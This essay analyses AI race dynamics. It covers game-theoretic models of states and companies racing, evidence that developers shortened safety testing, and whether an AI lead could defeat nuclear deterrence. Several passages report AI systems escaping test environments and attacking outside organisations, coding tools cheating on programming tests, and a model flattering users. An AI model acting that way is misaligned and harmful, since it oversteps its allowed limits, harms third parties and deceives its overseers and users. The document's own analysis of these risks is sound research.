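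In the mathematical version, two states are deciding when to deploy AGI. A successful AGI is worth V to the first state to deploy one, and the other gets nothing. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AI is safe, and otherwise both states suffer ruin, which costs each of them D. (Tan's D has nothing to do with the D in the repeated RAND model.) The expected payoffs are:

- for the state that deploys first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
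- for the other state, −(1 − π)D

Both lines include the same expected ruin, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is better than coming second whenever πV exceeds I, no matter how large D is. A state that considered only whether deployment was worthwhile in itself would wait until πV exceeded I plus the expected ruin. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", in which states deploy AI that they expect to leave them worse off.

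Suppose the AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, deployment costs 1, and ruin would mean a loss of D. A state will deploy once the prize is worth more than 2, but deployment is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 2 + D. The suicide region lies between these two values, so it runs from 2 to 12 if D is 10 and from 2 to 102 if D is 100. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger but doesn't make states more careful, because they still deploy once the prize is worth more than 2.

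The worked example above also has a suicide region, when H is between 7 and 9. If H is 8, two racing countries get −1 each, but a country that holds back while its rival races gets −1.2. Racing is therefore still the best reply to a racing rival, even though the result is a disaster. If both held back, they would get 7 each, and neither would want to start racing.

Tan acknowledges that the model's states compare going first only with coming second, not with both waiting. The RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's describes a race already under way, in which each state assumes its rival will accelerate. Tan's model therefore cannot show that fear of catastrophe is unable to stop a race, because it leaves out the outcome that such fear might bring about.

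The same assumption weakens Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence. Tan argues that greater losses from war do discourage a first strike in a nuclear stand-off, because a state that waits survives. But Tan assumes that the waiting state's rival also waits in the nuclear case and deploys in the AI case, and much of the difference between the two results comes from that assumption. Tan could reply that nuclear retaliation gives each side a reason to wait and that AI offers nothing similar. That may be true, but it would need a separate argument.

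Another assumption is that a state that holds back does nothing to reduce the danger. In the worked example, the careful country comes first a fifth of the time, so racing stops being the best reply to a racing rival when H reaches 9. If the careful country came first only once in 100 races, racing would remain the best reply until H reached 294. If it never came first, racing would be the best reply at any H, as in Tan's model. Yet the H at which mutual restraint becomes stable would rise only from 2.25 to about 3. Tan is right that a country may have no better option than racing once its rival races, but the race is not inevitable, because mutual restraint can still be stable.

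The two views lead to different predictions about a "warning shot", an AI disaster serious enough to frighten governments but not to destroy them. Tan expects it to change nothing, because the winner would still take everything. If the game lets both countries hold back, a disaster that raised their estimates of H from 2 to 5 would make mutual restraint stable for the first time, though they would still have to stop together.

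Sharing the prize would help on either view. In the worked example, raising the second prize from 4 to 8 lowers one threshold from 2.25 to 0.75 and the other from 9 to 3. Tan proposes a treaty to divide the gains from AGI, along with financial penalties for unsafe deployment. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) objects that Tan's remedies need an authority that can coerce states, and that no such authority exists. It proposes a voluntary scheme instead.

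### When risks accumulate

Rivals can also harm each other directly. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a single-round game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that arrive with AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition worse.

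In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, repeated rounds could make cooperation easier. Repetition gives rivals time to reward restraint but also more chances to do damage, so its effect evidently depends on what they can do to each other between rounds.

Root's last version includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI to others. These risks could create the conditions for cooperation on preventing that spread. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides figures for a related effect. In its game, two players earn 2 each per round if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both choose the safe one. Unsafe choices also add to a player's risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can each expect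 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Both would therefore do better to be safe once the risk exceeds about 13 per cent.

Even as risk accumulates, each player does better in every round by choosing the unsafe option, whatever the other does. The growing risk can therefore give rivals a reason to want an agreement without giving either a reason to be the first to choose the safe option.

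### What the models leave out

Abraham and colleagues assume that each government directs its own companies, but much of the speed comes from competition between companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. When there are few companies, achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for them, but above a critical number they race even though that payoff is negative. Washington and Beijing could therefore resolve their trust dilemma and still have races at home, unless each could hold its companies to the agreement.

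The countries in these models are usually equals, although the United States leads China. A lead can be added to the worked example by giving the leader an 80 per cent chance of winning when both countries choose the same strategy, 50 per cent if only the laggard accelerates and 95 per cent if only the leader does. If H is 2, the leader has no reason to start a race, because accelerating alone would reduce its payoff from 8.8 to 7.8. But the laggard would raise its payoff from 5.2 to 6 by accelerating alone. The leader would then do better to accelerate too, so the laggard's incentive is enough to start a race that leaves both countries 2 worse off than if neither had accelerated.

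If restraint means a complete pause, the leader may be the one tempted to race. As the LessWrong post points out, a country that expects to win may prefer racing to pausing when it thinks the chance of disaster is low.

Governments may also disagree about H. Suppose one puts it at 2 and the other at 5. The first accelerates whatever its rival does, and the second accelerates in response, even though it estimates that this leaves it with 2 instead of the 7 it could have had. The less worried government decides the outcome for both, unless the other's estimate is above 9. Two equally worried governments can also race by mistake if each thinks the other is unconcerned. Xi Jinping's warnings about losing control of AI would therefore matter more if Washington believed them.

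Disagreement about whose AI is safer makes matters even worse. Tan finds that when a state trusts its own precautions more than its rival's, fear of catastrophe makes it race harder. If it thinks its own AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's an 80 per cent chance, coming first is worth an extra tenth of D, the harm from a catastrophe. Tan sees this reasoning among the leaders of AI companies, including Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who have each justified building powerful AI by pointing to what less careful or less democratic developers might do. When both sides think this way, a larger D gives each a stronger reason to hurry, even though at least one of them must be wrong about who is safer.

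Most of these models also let a state choose only between speeding up and holding back, leaving out the option of attacking its rival's programme. In the original example with H at 5, a country with an accelerating rival gets 2 by racing and 1.2 by holding back. If it could force both programmes back to baseline, it would get 7 minus its losses from the attack, so attacking would be better than racing if those losses were less than 5. War with a nuclear power would bring vastly greater losses, but covert sabotage might keep them below 5.

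## How racing pressure affects safety precautions

A developer that has decided to race must still decide how careful to be. It can test a new model for a week or for three months, and it can spend its computing power on safety research or on training the next model. Precautions take time and money. How much developers skimp on them under racing pressure should depend on how many rivals they have, how much they fear losing and what they know about one another.

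### A model of corner-cutting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Complete safety therefore lowers a team's score by one point. A larger µ makes differences in capability matter more relative to that one-point reduction, so when µ is large, a weak team can rarely overtake a strong one by taking fewer precautions.

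Only the winner's precautions count. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all choose the same safety level s. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is 1 or more, teams choose complete safety.

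If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/k, capped at 1, where k = e(n − 1) + 1. Weak teams take more risks because they are less likely to win without them.

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. The runner-up can win by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. It does better this way if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, its expected utility if it lets the leader win. To remove this incentive, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

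Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might have gives the chance of disaster:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Its own capability | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k, otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Every team's capability | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e, otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the three chances are 0, 33 and 42 per cent. The other rows below change the number of teams, the enmity or µ:

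| | No capabilities | Its own | Every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

No real developer knows how to achieve complete safety, so the zeros shouldn't reassure anyone, and the comparisons between rows are more useful. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case, at an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

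Lower enmity reduces the danger regardless of what teams know, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could become less hostile by sharing technology or merging their projects. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that lower hostility can reduce risk. It models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe, and concludes that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the lagging state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

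### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Surprisingly, teams can be more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, a µ of 2 and capabilities of 1.9 and 1.7. If each knows only its own capability, both choose high safety levels, 0.95 and 0.85, because they know they are strong. The stronger team wins, with a 5 per cent chance of disaster. If they know each other's capabilities, the leader sees that its rival is only 0.2 behind and cuts its safety to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 per cent.

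Knowing the rival's capability can also make the winner more cautious. If the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 and each team knows only its own, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.45, because it is fairly weak and fears that its rival is stronger. Once it learns how far behind the rival is, it raises its safety level to 0.7. On average, though, this knowledge does more harm than good in this example, and increasingly so as µ grows, because doubling µ roughly halves the chance that the two teams are close in capability but cuts the chance that both are weak to a quarter.

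Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, luck matters too. A state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference between its score and its rival's, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning. If m is 10, the same lead gives 88 per cent. As m grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

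When luck matters a great deal, even an evenly matched state gains little by skimping on safety, so learning that a rival is close does less harm. Learning that a rival is far away still lets both states skimp less. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, open knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.2 gives a 77 per cent chance of winning. States that don't know even their own capability remain at least as safe as states that know only their own.

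Nobody can measure m directly, so Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how sure the racers are about what success requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and they were spending heavily and working in secret. AI in 2026 looks closer to 1942, since developers are confident that more computing power will produce better models. If so, an open race between close rivals could be the more dangerous kind.

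Emery-Xu and colleagues offer historical cases for the effect of information, but these are weaker evidence. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States knew it was close behind and hurried its own satellite programme. In the missile race of the same years, Soviet boasts led the US Air Force to believe, wrongly, that it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Both cases fit the model, but they are evidence of haste and expense, and it's unclear how far American engineers cut back on precautions.

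Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state's caution protects it less, because its rival may still cause a disaster. With an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, safety can fall by half. This version suits AI better than the original because several of the most serious AI accidents of 2026 happened during testing.

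### What developers have done

In 2025, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage pointed to shorter tests as a sign that developers were already cutting corners. He noted that companies' safety reports described external testing that lasted a few days to a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months.

Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain some of the change, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing a larger share of known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding tools cheated on programming problems. This argument isn't conclusive, because a company whose testing had become twice as efficient could halve its testing time and still catch the same share of faults. The faults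 support a milder criticism, that companies did not use the time they saved to make their models safer.

Brundage also cites the 2025 safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all said that the company might relax its safeguards if others did. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, had committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

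Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The commitments to delay depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost:

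- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will at least match their precautions, and will delay if it has to.

Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race against a careless competitor, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. The models predict the most skimping on safety in that kind of race.

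Anthropic's weaker promise does not necessarily mean weaker precautions, and the company says that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. Competition was also only part of its explanation. Anthropic (2026) describes two other problems, which a company with no competitors would also have faced: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. On the second problem, it cites a RAND report that judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

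The most direct evidence of skimping on safety comes from OpenAI. In September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* described emails in which two employees told top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. Months later, OpenAI models broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.

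David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and made a similar complaint in October. Reuters' *'Time for trial and error is over'* quotes him as writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

These accounts are good evidence that deadlines crowded out precautions, but weaker evidence that rivals were the reason, since a company without competitors can also have impatient managers. One outside security specialist told The New York Times that OpenAI had focused more on beating its competitors than on securing its systems, which is plausible but an outsider's opinion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic of the company, thought the trouble was in some sense specific to OpenAI, though other companies were not much better. Google,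 Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems. If OpenAI really is worse than competitors in the same race, its management must be partly to blame.

How a company uses its computing power may show its priorities better than how long it tests its models, since a chip running safety experiments cannot train the next model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team in 2024. They cite a report that the company had broken its promise to give the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured.

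### Rival companies and rival states

Almost all of this evidence concerns competition between companies. OpenAI's executives were worried about a release date, and Anthropic's new commitments refer to competing developers of any nationality. None of the accounts describes a government telling a laboratory to skip a test because of China.

The atomic bomb project is a precedent for direct pressure from a rival state. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations. The team found this very unlikely but was still worried when it tested the bomb in 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute some of the haste to uncertainty about Germany's progress, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. Although a project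 may need a rival to start hurrying, the hurry can continue after the rival stops being a threat. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, who observed that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

So far, rivalry between states has affected AI safety mainly by obstructing regulation. If every American developer had to meet the same standard, none could gain on the others by skimping on safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom this way. But the need to beat China was the main argument against such rules in September 2026, so fear of China helps keep American companies in a race with one another. Anthropic lists a political climate that favours competitiveness among the reasons for its new policy.

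Some cutbacks in safety work have causes other than racing pressure. In early 2025, a general cost-cutting drive to dismiss probationary federal employees targeted most of the government's AI staff, including safety specialists. The drive had no obvious connection with China.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues helps to explain why it is hard to say whether rivalry between companies or between two states is worse. The answer depends on the level of enmity, which nobody has measured. More companies than states are racing, but losing to a domestic competitor costs a company mostly money, while each state might regard the other's victory as close to a disaster. Suppose µ is 2 and each racer knows only its own capability. Two states with an enmity of 1 have a 33 per cent chance of disaster. Five companies have a 24 per cent chance if their enmity is 0.3, and a 44 per cent chance if it is 0.5.

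Rivalry between states may even strengthen one precaution, protecting models from theft. A US government that wants to stay ahead of China has a strong reason to stop Chinese spies from stealing American models, so it might help companies improve their security. It gains less of an advantage over China from careful checks on whether a model will obey its makers.

### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

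In both models, safety precautions only put a developer at a disadvantage, but some safety work makes a product better. One participant in *AI arms race*, a discussion on LessWrong, objected that AI systems must be safe in some respects to work in the real world at all. For example, if a coding assistant fakes its results, customers want that fixed as much as safety researchers do. This argument applies to faults that users notice, but it applies much less to monitoring during internal tests, which OpenAI's employees were asking for.

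A related argument, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present although they oppose racing, is that faster progress helps safety research. On this view, researchers learn more about controlling powerful AI when they have it to study, and the AI can do some of the research. If this is right, slowing everyone down might improve safety less than it appears to. But the argument supports building models sooner, and a developer who accepts it could still test each model thoroughly.

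Competition can also spread good practice. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own in 2023, and that some companies later copied its filters against biological weapons. It also found that the safeguards required at its third safety level, which it introduced in May 2025, had a reasonable cost. Companies will probably keep precautions this inexpensive even under considerable racing pressure. Anthropic doubts that this will remain true of the stricter levels.

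Accidents give companies another reason to be careful. After its models escaped, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, both of which slowed it in the race. But the prospect of such setbacks did not persuade its executives to act on the warnings they had received. Part of the harm also fell on outsiders such as Hugging Face, and a company that doesn't bear all the harm from its accidents will spend too little on preventing them.

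Finally, testing may have become more efficient, as Brundage partly concedes. Testing less often also does not necessarily mean cutting corners. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full risk assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. But some tests are hard to speed up. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people make biological weapons, and reports that stronger models become available before such studies finish. Fast development can therefore make careful testing less useful even when developers skip none of it.

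### How to measure the effect

The easiest question to settle is whether tests have become shorter because methods have improved. Independent testers could examine each model for several months after its release and count the serious faults its developer missed. If models with short tests had no more missed faults than equally capable models with long ones, better methods would explain the shorter tests. If they had many more, companies would be trading safety for speed.

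To find out whether rivals cause companies to shorten their safety tests, researchers would need the start and end dates of each company's tests and a record of what the company knew at the time about its competitors' plans. They could then check whether tests got shorter when a competing release was close. Comparing the effects of American and Chinese competitors would help separate domestic competition from international competition. For example, researchers could check whether American companies shortened their tests after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, and whether they did so by more than after an American competitor's launch.

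Knowing how many days each precaution adds to a release would also help, because it would give a rough value for µ. If full testing takes two weeks and the leading companies are usually two months apart, skipping it will rarely change who wins, and executives who skip it take a risk for very little gain. If the companies are a few days apart, executives have a real incentive to skip it. The companies already have most of these figures. Anthropic's new policy provides for outside experts to review its risk reports in some circumstances, and those reviewers could ask for the figures.

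## Whether a lead in AI can give one state decisive power

Much of the fear behind the AI race, and most of the hope of winning it, depends on the belief that the best AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Tan, for example, assumes that AGI brings absolute domination and that the loser cannot retaliate, so the losing state in the model gets nothing. A loser that still had a working nuclear deterrent would keep much of what it values and would have less reason to race.

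*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that to gain decisive power over a nuclear-armed rival, a state leading in AI would have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation to a level it could accept. It would also have to keep the harm that low while its rivals tried to raise it.

### The argument that a small lead could be enough

The best-known case for a decisive lead is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out the reasoning that Aschenbrenner shares with several other writers:

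1. AI does most of the work of AI research, so progress speeds up.
2. A small lead grows, because the country with the better AI also has the better researchers.
3. The leader turns its AI into new weapons or far greater economic output.
4. The weapons or the wealth defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

Aschenbrenner thinks it is plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Better sensors and targeting would improve missile defence, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

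*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue others in most disputes while their nuclear deterrents still worked. A cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure might provide it. A "strategic monopoly", the only one of the two that is a decisive strategic advantage, would overcome the deterrents too, for example by making the oceans transparent so that submarines could be found.

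The argument holds only if all four of its steps do. If each step has a 70 per cent chance of holding, assuming the previous ones held, the whole argument has a 24 per cent chance. A rival would have reason to worry about a chance that high, even though it is too low for a state to base a plan for world domination on it.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power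 was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI is weaker at research that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest.

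Faster research can widen a lead in ability without making it longer in time. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and its pace doubles once its AI reaches a certain level. Six months later the follower reaches that level and doubles its own pace. The follower is still six months behind, but the leader now covers in six months what used to take a year, so the gap in ability has doubled. The gap will grow again only if the pace rises again. A runaway lead therefore requires research to keep accelerating, and a single doubling at Anthropic is weak evidence of that. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion.

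### What a lead of six months amounts to

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, provide a way to put a number on a lead. They measure a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A lead of m months is therefore worth a factor of 2^(m/3.6):

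| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | If the pace doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 10 |
| 12 months | 10 | 100 |

The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. On the same trend, a country six months behind would have models that reach about 8.5 hours, and a country a year behind would have models that reach 2.7 hours.

The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons themselves to errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in those estimates. The doubling time changed by at most 10 per cent, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a 10 per cent change in the doubling time, a year's lead would still mean horizons between 8 and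 13 times as long.

None of these factors measures military power. A model that can complete tasks ten times as long is not ten times as clever, and a tenfold increase does not always mean the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The tasks also have clear answers, and a model needs to succeed only half the time, whereas a nuclear attack that worked half the time would be a catastrophe for the attacker.

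A state with a large advantage in design still has to build equipment that works. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. The paper warns that defenders might not adapt fast enough if AI sped up science. But an attacker also depends on factories, crews and test ranges, which would slow it down too.

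Military success also does not rise in proportion to ability. If an attacker could find one of its enemy's ten submarines and AI made it eight times better at finding them, it would find eight, and the other two could still fire.

### How rivals catch up

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a long series of capability levels. A country whose AI is at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15, but it may have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. A country may therefore need a wide lead to gain decisive power, and its rivals have cheap ways to narrow that lead.

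Rivals can catch up by stealing the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, the highest of which would keep out the best-resourced state spies. They put AI companies at level two or three and think it very unlikely that any quick fix could raise them to level four within months. Rivals can also train their own models on the leading model's outputs, which is called distillation, or hire the leader's staff. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, suspects that the leading laboratories are close in capability largely because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them.

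If governments treated these secrets as a matter of national security, fewer would leak. AI might also help companies find weaknesses in their defences, but nobody knows whether it will help defenders more than thieves.

A country that steals a model still needs computers to run it. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run only about a tenth as many copies, which would be a severe handicap once the copies were doing the research. It would also get only the current model, and at the present pace the leader's models would have a time horizon 3.2 times as long six months later. Espionage would therefore keep a rival close only if the rival could repeat the theft and had enough chips. China's spies may be good enough, but its chip shortage makes the theft of a model less of a threat.

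### Fearon's reply

James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that any lead in AI would defeat nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating that enemy's army, so it does not need to match the enemy's wealth or conventional forces. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 2 per cent of China's and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but cannot make North Korea give up its own.

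North Korea is an imperfect example, because it could also do terrible damage to Seoul with conventional missiles. It is still good evidence that a poor state can deter others as long as its weapons can survive an attack. The example doesn't show whether such weapons would survive an attack planned with superintelligence.

To escape retaliation, the attacker would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, missile trucks, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse them against a real enemy's forces.

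If a strike on an enemy's missiles requires 1,000 independent steps to work, and each is 99.9 per cent reliable, the strike has a 37 per cent chance of success. For a 99 per cent chance, each step must be about 99.999 per cent reliable. Planners could add backups, but the backups would fail too if they were wrong about where the enemy hides its missiles. Fearon argues that without realistic tests, even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the odds.

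The defender would also respond. Fearon lists many countermeasures, most of which have weaknesses:

| Threat | Countermeasure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacks the systems that launch the weapons | "Air-gapping", or disconnecting them from outside networks | Submarines still need to receive orders |
| AI predicts how the defender will retaliate | Choosing the route by a coin toss | Doesn't hide the weapons beforehand |
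| AI tracks submarines and missile trucks | Decoys, or moving submarines to large inland lakes | Takes time and money |
| AI makes missile defence nearly perfect | Smuggling small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country, or sending them by underwater drone | Could cause a crisis if discovered |

A smuggled nuclear bomb is the hardest countermeasure to rule out, and the most alarming. Fearon points out that smugglers move huge volumes of drugs despite great efforts to stop them, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. A bomb hidden in a port might restore deterrence, but finding it would not reassure the target government. Fearon accepts that such efforts to restore the ability to retaliate could create new dangers.

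### Finding submarines

Nuclear weapons are generally hardest to find when they are on submarines. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explains that submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and the vessels are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. An AI-assisted search would combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, which is called sensor fusion.

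Fearon draws on the analyst Edward Geist, who argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that no computer can do the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike, because the problem is too complex and there is too little information. For example, if three sensors each pick up the same 20 objects, a computer has to work out which signals belong together from about 6 × 10³⁶ possible matchings. Adding one decoy multiplies that number by 441.

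This is not conclusive, because computers often find good answers to such problems without checking every combination. The lack of information is harder to overcome. If a decoy sounds exactly like a submarine, no amount of computing can distinguish them by sound, and the defender can use AI to design better decoys.

Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow channels to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy accepts that such periods could return, but a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find them all. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick that expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Forecasts like this depend on countries having time to respond, as the interviewer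 Luisa Rodriguez pointed out, and very rapid AI progress could leave them too little.

### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues against Fearon's view in technical detail. It argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive to be practical, but that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leading state could then afford vast fleets of radar satellites to look for submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived the attack.

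In the longer study, Pimpale also argues that the attacker would have fewer targets to find, because in peacetime most nuclear weapons are in known places: silos, ports, airfields and the garrisons of missile trucks. Only a few submarines are at sea. A surprise attack with missiles launched from nearby submarines could arrive in under ten minutes, before leaders had time to order retaliation. The United States has only 44 missile interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success, but Pimpale thinks AI could make it affordable to put about 100,000 in space.

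The savings may be smaller than that. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of their spending AI might replace. Between 31 and 51 per cent goes on producing what they sell, and the rest on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by two thirds or more. Pimpale expects some savings in production, because engineers do part of the work and because the price of many components mostly reflects design and testing.

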